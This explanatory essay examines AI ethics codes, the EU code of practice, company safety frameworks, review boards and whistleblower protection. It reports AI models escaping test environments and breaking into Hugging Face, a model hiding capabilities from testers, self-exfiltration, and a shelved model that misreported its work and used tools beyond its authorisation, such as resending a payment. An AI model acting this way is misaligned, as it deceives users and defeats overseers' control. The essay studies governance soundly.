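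Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined measurable levels of risk, called tiers, and must leave a safety margin. Suppose it rules out any model that escapes unnoticed from a monitored test environment in more than 10% of attempts, then lowers that limit to 6% because the model might be hiding its ability. A model that escapes in 7% of attempts would fail. The company could not release it, and would have to add safeguards and repeat the whole process.

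The company in this example chose the 10% itself. The drafters required companies to justify their tiers but set no maximum, so another company might choose 30% and release a much more dangerous model. Loss of control has no equivalent of a boiler's maximum pressure, so the drafters may have been sensible not to invent a number, but the company that wants to sell the model still makes the most important decision in the procedure.

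### Where the code goes further than the professional codes

The engineer who found the deception would get more help from this chapter than from the ACM, IEEE or AAAI codes. Signatories promise to proceed with the "development", release or "use" of a model only if the risks are acceptable, and "use" includes the company's own use. Her employer would therefore have to justify its plan to give the model to its researchers for three months. This only partly closes the gap, because the company must complete the full assessment before release but might run only the quick tests before then.

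The company must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe the limits of the company's safeguards, such as when training on bad behaviour makes future bad behaviour harder to spot. None of the professional codes dealt with that problem. Another example of what to report is that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read, as AISI found with recent models.

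Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become important, since few people can test such systems well. A company that relies on it only has to take the extra uncertainty into account.

When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on what the model contributed to:

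- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The period is shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach can keep spreading while the company writes its report.

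Employees get weaker protection than the independent evaluators. Companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. For employees, the drafters listed not retaliating only as one possible sign of a "healthy risk culture". That sign covers only retaliation against people who learned about these risks through their work for the company, have reasonable grounds to believe the information, and publish it or give it to the authorities. EU whistleblower law applies separately, but the drafters thought it had gaps and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The Commission has since opened one, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the new powers.

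### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. Many of the others are small firms with no model advanced enough for that chapter to matter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list.

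Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The second complaint has some merit, because companies that sign make promises about development, a stage the Act may not cover. But Meta must still comply with the Act, and signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

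### Can the Commission punish a failed test?

The duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct a problem or take a model off the market, and impose fines. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

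In one of the first cases, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. Anthropic also disclosed three breaches of its own.

OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commission's first requests to makers of advanced models covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month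 or slip to January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the legislators never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escape puts an agent into service. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model gets out and affects the EU's market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)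 summarises both arguments from the Euronews report.

Scannell seems to have the stronger case on the wording alone. The exemption depends on what the company has done with the model, and an escape doesn't put the model on sale. The comparison with a virus is a good reason for a law about escapes, but it doesn't show that the EU already has one.

The Commission has a better argument if it looks beyond the escape. A company that sells an advanced model must assess and reduce its risks, and the drafters of the code, citing the Act's introductory text, took this to cover the model's whole life, including development before release. If a company later releases a model that escaped from a test, or a close relative of it, the Commission can ask whether the risk assessment took the escape into account. Similarly, Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count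 as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading would still stretch the exemption if the company never released the model.

Much may also depend on whether employees were already using the models. Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending with any deployment, internal or external, but notes that it is unclear how the Act treats general-purpose models used only inside a company. The ACM's use of the word "deployed" raises the same question, but the Act carries fines. If the courts side with the companies, a developer could train and test an extremely dangerous system with little to fear from the Act until it wanted to use or sell it.

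Ordinary law has no such exemption. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### What gets lost in risk management

The table compares six of the documents.

| Document | Names AGI? | Shutting systems down | Outside review | People who report risks | Who should benefit | Enforcement |
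|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE chapter (2016–17) | Yes | Systems should not resist | Board of impartial experts | Should be free to tell other researchers | All humanity | None |
| Asilomar principles (2017) | Superintelligence only | "Control measures" for self-improving systems | No | No | All humanity | None |
| ACM code (2018) | No | No | Peer review where appropriate | Must report, with little protection | The public | Expulsion of members |
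| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | No | Yes, "as appropriate" | No | No | People and the planet | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | No | Left to the organisation | Audit of management, for a certificate | Process for raising concerns | Left to the organisation | Loss of the certificate |
| EU code, safety chapter (2025) | No | Companies assess the risk of losing this ability | Yes, with two exceptions | No retaliation, as a sign of good practice | Not specified | Fines under the AI Act |

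The later documents don't use the term AGI, but the EU chapter still covers more of the IEEE committee's fears than most guidelines that do. It addresses particular capabilities, such as evading oversight or automating AI research, which a company can test for one by one, so no one has to decide when AGI has arrived.

The committee's preference for systems that are safe by design has nearly disappeared from the EU's code. Most of the drafters' example safeguards are restraints, such as filtering a model's outputs, training it to refuse requests, and limiting who may use it. The drafters also mentioned techniques that could give strong mathematical guarantees about behaviour, but a company may choose freely from the list. A model that would cause great harm without its filters can therefore pass if the filters are good enough. Nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable model that needs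 no restraints, so a stricter rule might have amounted to a ban on highly capable models.

Beneficence gets the weakest treatment in both the standards and the codes. The EU code's stated aims are to improve the internal market and to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Its safety chapter mentions benefits, such as a model's usefulness in medicine, mainly as something safeguards should not needlessly destroy. Companies must look for harm but do not have to show that a model does any good. ISO and the IEC let each organisation set its own objectives, which can include helping people but don't have to.

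This is defensible because inspectors can look for evidence of harm, but they would find it very hard to judge whether a model does enough good, and many people would not want a regulator to try. Governments could instead share the wealth through taxes, but mostly among their own citizens, whereas Bostrom's principle applied to everyone.

The company in the earlier example, whose AGI made its owners $40 trillion a year and left a billion people poorer, might pass every step of the EU's procedure. The procedure includes economic security and the concentration of power among the risks that companies should consider, so the company could not ignore these harms entirely. But a risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU's market. If those billion people all lived outside Europe, in India for instance, the company could leave them out of its assessment.

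## Do ethics codes change what developers decide?

Nobody can fine an engineer for ignoring the ACM's code or *Ethically Aligned Design*, whereas the European Commission can fine a company that neglects the risks of its models. The ACM's code and similar guidance work only if they change people's decisions. Few researchers have tested whether they do, and the tests concern ordinary software and AI, not AGI. The evidence so far suggests that merely reading a code has little effect on decisions, and that a code probably has more effect where an employer or the law gives people a reason to follow it.

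### An experiment with the ACM code

The ACM intends its code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company and responded to 11 short scenarios. Seven came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of business students.

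The vignettes covered topics including customers' data, honesty, poor code and the responsibility to report problems. In one, based on a dispute between Waymo and Uber, a developer could either download company data to a personal drive and work at home or stay late at the office. Another resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen's software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. For each vignette, participants chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

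About half the participants (78 people) were told that the ACM code was central to the company's culture. They saw a brief version and could open the full text in another tab. The control group of 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. This was still true after excluding the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company's background page.

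The most discouraging result came from the Dieselgate question, where 43% of the professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 38% of those who did not.

Even so, the null result doesn't rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation, with about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the code changed the answers of more than a quarter of them. On the vignette about reporting a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular answer, compared with 59% of the control group, and the students differed by a similar margin. With 11 vignettes, a gap that size could easily be chance, but a code that influenced one developer in ten would have produced similar figures. The control group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code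 with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics.

Murphy-Hill said only that the team was "unable to find any effect" in his university's announcement, NC State (2018). Hagendorff went further, writing that the effectiveness of codes is almost zero and that they do not change the behaviour of people in the tech community. The experiment can't support that claim, because it measured what people said they would do after one short reading. It didn't test the effect of a course on the code, a real threat of expulsion, or years among colleagues who take the code seriously.

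Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites a meta-analysis that may explain the difference. In that analysis, the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

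In the same experiment, none of the 19 students who recognised the Dieselgate story would have written the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow such news may already be more scrupulous, and only one professional mentioned the scandal, so it is unclear whether knowing about it would have helped the professionals. But if the story itself made the difference, a professional society might do more good by teaching developers about the AI incidents of 2026 than by adding another clause to its code.

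### What AI practitioners report

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. Researchers have mostly asked AI practitioners about their work instead. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants, and only two of the 161 included controlled experiments. The literature is therefore much better evidence of what practitioners think than of what caused them to think it.

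Practitioners have become more aware of ethical issues. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some thought it raised no such issues. Participants in later studies more often recognised the issues and knew that their companies had policies on them. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice is better than comparing two different samples, though it still relies on their own accounts.

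Testing a model for unfair treatment of different groups used to depend on individual enthusiasts, and one team's managers had told it to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Since 2023, more practitioners have described established procedures for such tests, and some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. This is close to what one would expect from the meta-analysis, since performance targets give people a reason to do the work even when nobody is enthusiastic about it.

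However, awareness does not guarantee skill or time. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often still lack training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft and all nine have published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but may be inclined to see progress in it.

Other recent studies also find a gap between principles and daily work:

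- Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries and found that familiarity with ethics principles varied by role and region.
- *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), based on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners, concludes that organisations do too little to put guidelines into operation.
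- *Bridging the gap* (2025) reports, from interviews with managers and executives, that companies apply ethical principles less widely than one might expect. A survey of developers in the same study found that their confidence in their own abilities and the expectations of people around them affected whether they developed ethical AI.

The last finding suggests that a code can influence a developer whose whole team expects her to follow it, because she would not want to disappoint her colleagues. McNamara and colleagues could not have detected this effect because their participants answered a questionnaire alone.

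### A conference that required an answer

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, went further than publishing principles and required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad, on society. Researchers build careers on papers at NeurIPS, so the organisers had more influence over them than the ACM has over most of its members.

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Roughly 10% of authors effectively opted out, as the rules allowed, some by writing only "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers, which is reasonable because the social effects of theoretical work are harder to foresee.

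The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of today's language models. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. It is the best example of what the requirement could produce, from the paper that arguably mattered most for AGI. But the statement accompanied a model OpenAI had already built. By the time researchers submit a paper, they have usually made the decisions an impact statement might have changed.

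Authors also tended to emphasize positive consequences. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and words related to "negative" 3.6 times, though word counts are a crude measure. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 statements closely and found that some omitted negative consequences or denied that there were any. Authors discussed efficiency in 30% of the statements, bias in 24% and privacy in 19%. Loss of control was not among the eleven types of impact the researchers identified.

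The incentives explain much of this. In a survey of 50 researchers, most had spent less than two hours on their statement, and many regarded it as a burden. The organisers gave little guidance, and they contradicted themselves by saying that a paper could not be rejected solely because of its impact statement but might be rejected on ethical grounds. Authors might therefore have thought it safer to write three bland sentences than to describe a serious danger and risk an ethics review.

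NeurIPS replaced the separate statement in 2021 with a checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page to make up for this, but they could fill it with more results instead.

The NeurIPS conference later added a code of ethics, and its organisers can reject work that violates the code. Under the safety clause, researchers should consider whether their technology could foreseeably injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse. The code does not mention AGI, although "side effects" would cover many of the failures that worried the IEEE's committee.

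Ethics codes rarely change what developers decide. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers says that reviewers only advise the programme committee, which decides whether to accept a paper, and that the process is not punitive. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation, but in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. By contrast, the NeurIPS checklist guidelines say that a paper submitted without the checklist is rejected without review. The organisers are thus much stricter about whether researchers answer than about how well they answer. This experience shows that a venue can get nearly everyone to write something about ethics, but it doesn't show that any researcher abandoned or redesigned a project as a result. The requirement also doesn't cover models that a company keeps out of published papers, even if they are its most capable ones.

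### What medicine has that AI lacks

Ethical principles have had a deeper influence on medicine. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that they work there because doctors have four things that AI developers lack:

- common aims, and duties to the people they serve
- a professional history with established norms
- proven ways of turning principles into practice
- legal and professional accountability.

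Mittelstadt contrasts AI development with medicine, where doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and professional codes and law oblige doctors to put patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their employers' main duty is to shareholders. This has changed only slightly for AGI, because OpenAI's directors must put the mission first in safety decisions, but that duty binds only one company. On safety, at least, AGI developers have more in common with the public than Mittelstadt's argument allows. A permanent loss of control would harm them too, whereas the designer of a hiring program loses nothing when it rejects a good applicant. But this shared interest gives nobody a reason to share the profits, and companies may stop acting on it if they are racing and each thinks its rivals are more reckless.

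Medicine's norms also grew out of its disasters. The American Medical Association's first code, adopted in 1847, took a paternalistic view of doctors' duties. Later rules put more weight on patients' choices, partly in response to atrocities. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines, may never meet the people they harm, and work in teams so large that it is hard to say who made a mistake. The agent break-ins of 2026 could shape AI's norms in a similar way. AISI changed how it runs evaluations after its own incident, but its new practice is not yet a norm for everyone who builds such agents.

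Developers have made more progress on methods. In medicine, ethics committees, hospital policies and earlier cases tell doctors what a principle means in practice. When Mittelstadt wrote, AI developers had to decide for themselves what a word like "fair" required, and reasonable people could reach conflicting answers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice now have a procedure with scenarios, tests, risk levels and deadlines. This procedure is still unproven, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, whereas a drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy.

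Accountability has changed most, though mainly for companies. Individual developers still face nothing comparable to the malpractice suits and loss of licence that a negligent doctor can face. Mittelstadt wanted AI ethics to focus on organisations as well as individuals, and the EU can now hold companies to account by fining them, subject to a disputed exemption for research and testing. He also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI. A licence for AGI work would be easier to introduce than one for all programmers, because few companies do such work, but examiners would need an agreed standard of competence, and current methods are not yet good enough to provide one.

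Mittelstadt's comparison does not prove that a profession needs all four features. Boiler makers had no patients or Hippocratic oath, but they had a measurable limit and a law that enforced it, and their code worked. For AGI, the gaps in methods and accountability therefore seem more urgent than the lack of a long professional history, which nobody can supply quickly.

### Are codes window dressing?

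A harsher criticism is that companies want codes to be weak. Hagendorff argues that when companies write their own guidelines, they suggest to legislators that self-regulation is enough and so discourage binding law. They can also calm public criticism while carrying on as before. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote that ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". He also claims that ethical considerations serve mainly as public relations, citing the philosopher Paula Boddington's 2017 book on codes of ethics for AI.

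Mittelstadt's version of the criticism does not depend on anyone's motives. Signing a vague code places no burden on a developer and immediately improves its reputation, so a careless company has as much reason to sign as a careful one. Outsiders therefore learn very little from a signature. The criticism applies well to a charter that a company can interpret and rewrite for itself, but less well to the IEEE's AGI chapter, which was only ever a draft, so no company could use it to show that it had met a standard.

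The EU published ethics guidelines in 2019 and later passed an AI Act with large fines, so the criticism was a poor prediction of what would happen to the law in Europe. Guidelines may still have delayed or weakened laws there or elsewhere, but showing that would require evidence about legislators' decisions, and Hagendorff's argument is mostly theoretical.

Defenders of codes can reply that codes seldom change decisions directly but can influence them through teaching, standards, purchasing and law. On this view, McNamara and colleagues would have missed the benefit, because it takes years to appear and often reaches people who have never read the code.

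Ethics codes are certainly taught to students, but it is much less certain that this changes what graduates do at work. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved their *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* as a standard for teaching as well as practice. A course at the University of New Mexico has students read the ACM code before a discussion. Its optional reading is the paper by McNamara and colleagues, from which students can learn that the code may not change developers' decisions.

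There is better evidence for the influence of law than for that of codes. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, European practitioners often traced their awareness of privacy and security to the EU's data protection law, and practitioners put privacy first in all four surveys that ranked ethical concerns. But Australian practitioners said that their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles had shaped their awareness, so a government guideline can have some influence even without penalties.

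Ethics codes could also plausibly influence developers through standards, since the IEEE's ethics initiative led to a published standard on well-being. Influence through purchasing has the least evidence. A hospital could refuse to buy a scheduling system whose maker has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but there seems to be no study of whether such demands change how developers build AI.

This defence is hard to refute, because its supporters can credit an old code with almost any later law that resembles it. To test it, someone would have to trace particular clauses from a code into a course, contract or statute, and then find out whether developers acted differently. The defence is also a reason to make codes specific. A teacher or legislator who starts from the ACM's code will find a duty to reassess unpredictable machine learning systems, but nothing about whether a system should accept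 being shut down.

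## Have AI companies done what the guidelines recommend?

AI companies have done part of what the IEEE's committee recommended, usually in a weaker form than it intended. Several have bodies that review safety, most of the leading ones publish thresholds that trigger extra precautions, and California and the European Union protect some employees who report dangers. There is less evidence that companies have followed the advice to put significantly more effort into safety. There is also little evidence that any of these changes happened because of a guideline.

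Few experts in a 2023 survey opposed the practices themselves. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for testing models for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before deployment and letting outsiders audit models. Respondents from the companies agreed more strongly than the academics, with an average rating of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2.

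The team chose its experts by hand and drew many of the statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, so high agreement is not very surprising. Support was weakest where a practice might help a competitor or hold back a product. Notifying other laboratories got the lowest average rating (0.4), and avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement (16.2%). Still, a company that neglects outside audits today can't excuse itself by saying the idea is new or controversial.

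### Review boards

The IEEE's committee wanted boards of impartial experts who would work with researchers from the start of a project. None of the four best-known attempts at such a board quite fits that description.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can stop | Known decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board (agreed in 2014) | Google never published the names | Unclear | None |
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (2019) | Eight outsiders | Nothing | None, as Google dissolved it after nine days |
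| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (2024) | Board members, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | The release of a model | None made public by late 2025 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | No release directly, but it elects directors | Its choice of directors, such as Reed Hastings in 2025 |

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google. In 2019 *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported on a legal agreement that would give this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Outsiders can't tell whether this power still exists or who would exercise it. Google DeepMind now relies on internal bodies, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg. Members of these bodies work for the company, so they aren't impartial in the committee's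 sense, but an internal board can still influence the company's decisions. Schuett writes in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that an earlier DeepMind review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

The members of Google's advisory council, by contrast, were publicly known. More than 2,500 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and Google cancelled the council before it had met. It would have met four times a year and could only have offered advice. The IEEE's committee had recommended members with varied knowledge and experience but had not considered what a company should do if its own staff objected to a member's views.

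OpenAI's committee has the formal power to halt a release. Altman sat on it when the board created it in May 2024 but left that September, when Kolter took over as chair. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's power one of their conditions for the 2025 restructuring, so OpenAI can't quietly abolish it. In practice, the committee gets involved late. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, other leaders approve or reject them, and the committee oversees the decision. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has intervened or, if it hasn't, whether it saw no need to or was unwilling.

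Anthropic's trust works even more slowly. The trustees can elect a majority of the company's directors, and the directors can replace the chief executive. This gives the trustees considerable influence over the company's long-term direction but very little over an imminent model release. Anthropic has also disclosed that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This safeguard exists in case the trust performs badly, but investors could also use it against a trust that performs well at their expense.

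### From Seoul to the safety frameworks

Companies have come closer to following the committee's advice to decide in advance which events would trigger a review. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

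A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for doing this. The company names the capabilities it is concerned about, defines the level at which each would be dangerous, tests its models as they improve, and adds safeguards when a model reaches that level. OpenAI's framework has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

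These thresholds are a clear improvement on the committee's examples, which had no definitions. For computer security, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that, with suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each stage. Testers can at least try to establish whether a model meets this definition. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, so a company can still sell a model that crosses its own highest threshold.

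Companies also set the thresholds and can move them. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would not help if less careful developers carried on. This race between developers led Bostrom to propose his common good principle, and the Seoul signatories could not enforce their promise to stay out of it.

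### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas.

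One was deception, since the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and would sometimes use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. In a hypothetical case, a user might ask it to find out why a payment had failed, and it might log in to the bank, send the money again and report only that the problem was fixed.

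OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, which the committee's three triggers would have missed. OpenAI's capability thresholds don't explain the decision either, since GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical threshold and gone on sale. The decision is encouraging because the 2026 incidents also involved agents that exceeded their authority.

OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), but outsiders don't know where the bar was or how far below it the model fell. They also don't know what part the board's committee played, or whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the model. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision set the company back by perhaps a month or two. Giving up a year's lead would have been stronger evidence that the company is willing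 to hold back a model that falls short.

OpenAI has begun to apply similar checks earlier. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and paused its largest planned training run, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Engineers prepare them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI described this as a goal and admitted that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

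OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment. The company added that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The ACM's code leaves unclear whether "deployed" includes a company's own use. OpenAI's policy would settle that, at least for its own engineers, but the company wrote the policy for itself.

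### Reporting without retribution

The committee thought researchers should be able to tell the wider research community that their laboratory was falling behind on safety. For years OpenAI's contracts discouraged former employees from doing so. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

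Altman apologised within days and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. But the threat had applied to people who knew more than almost anyone else about how the company handled dangerous models, and outsiders can't know what they would have said without it.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let employees go public if those channels failed. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them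 did not yet involve breaking the law.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

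SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It would probably protect the engineer whose model hides its hacking ability from testers, but not a colleague in sales who saw the same results. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Her evidence is relevant because the definition includes a model that evades its developer's control, but a court might question whether a few suspicious test results show a danger that large. This part of the law would not protect her if she told researchers at another laboratory.

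European law protects more kinds of people. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, extends to contractors, former employees and job applicants. It also protects some public disclosures, for instance where the authorities have failed to act. But there must be a breach, or reasonable grounds to believe there is one, and the Act's exemption for research and testing might mean there is none while the model is still in the laboratory. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would protect contractors as well as employees.

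Financial penalties under the California law are small. A developer that breaks the law's rules on publishing frameworks or reporting incidents faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of yearly sales for a company that sells $20 billion. The EU could fine the same company up to 600 times as much. Employees' right to sue over retaliation may be the stronger deterrent in California.

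### Effort and openness

Companies seldom publish comparable figures for their safety budgets or staff, so it is hard to tell how much effort they put into safety. Researchers count papers instead. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The number of safety articles grew quickly over that period, but other AI research grew too. The estimate is now old, and it omits companies' unpublished research, which probably includes much of their most relevant work.

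OpenAI made the best-known promise to put resources into safety in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. The company dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders left. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything near 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

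No respondent to Schuett and colleagues' survey disagreed that a significant fraction of a laboratory's staff should work on safety rather than capabilities. But "significant" could mean 5% or 50%, and the IEEE's committee didn't give a figure either, so it is hard to accuse any company of falling short.

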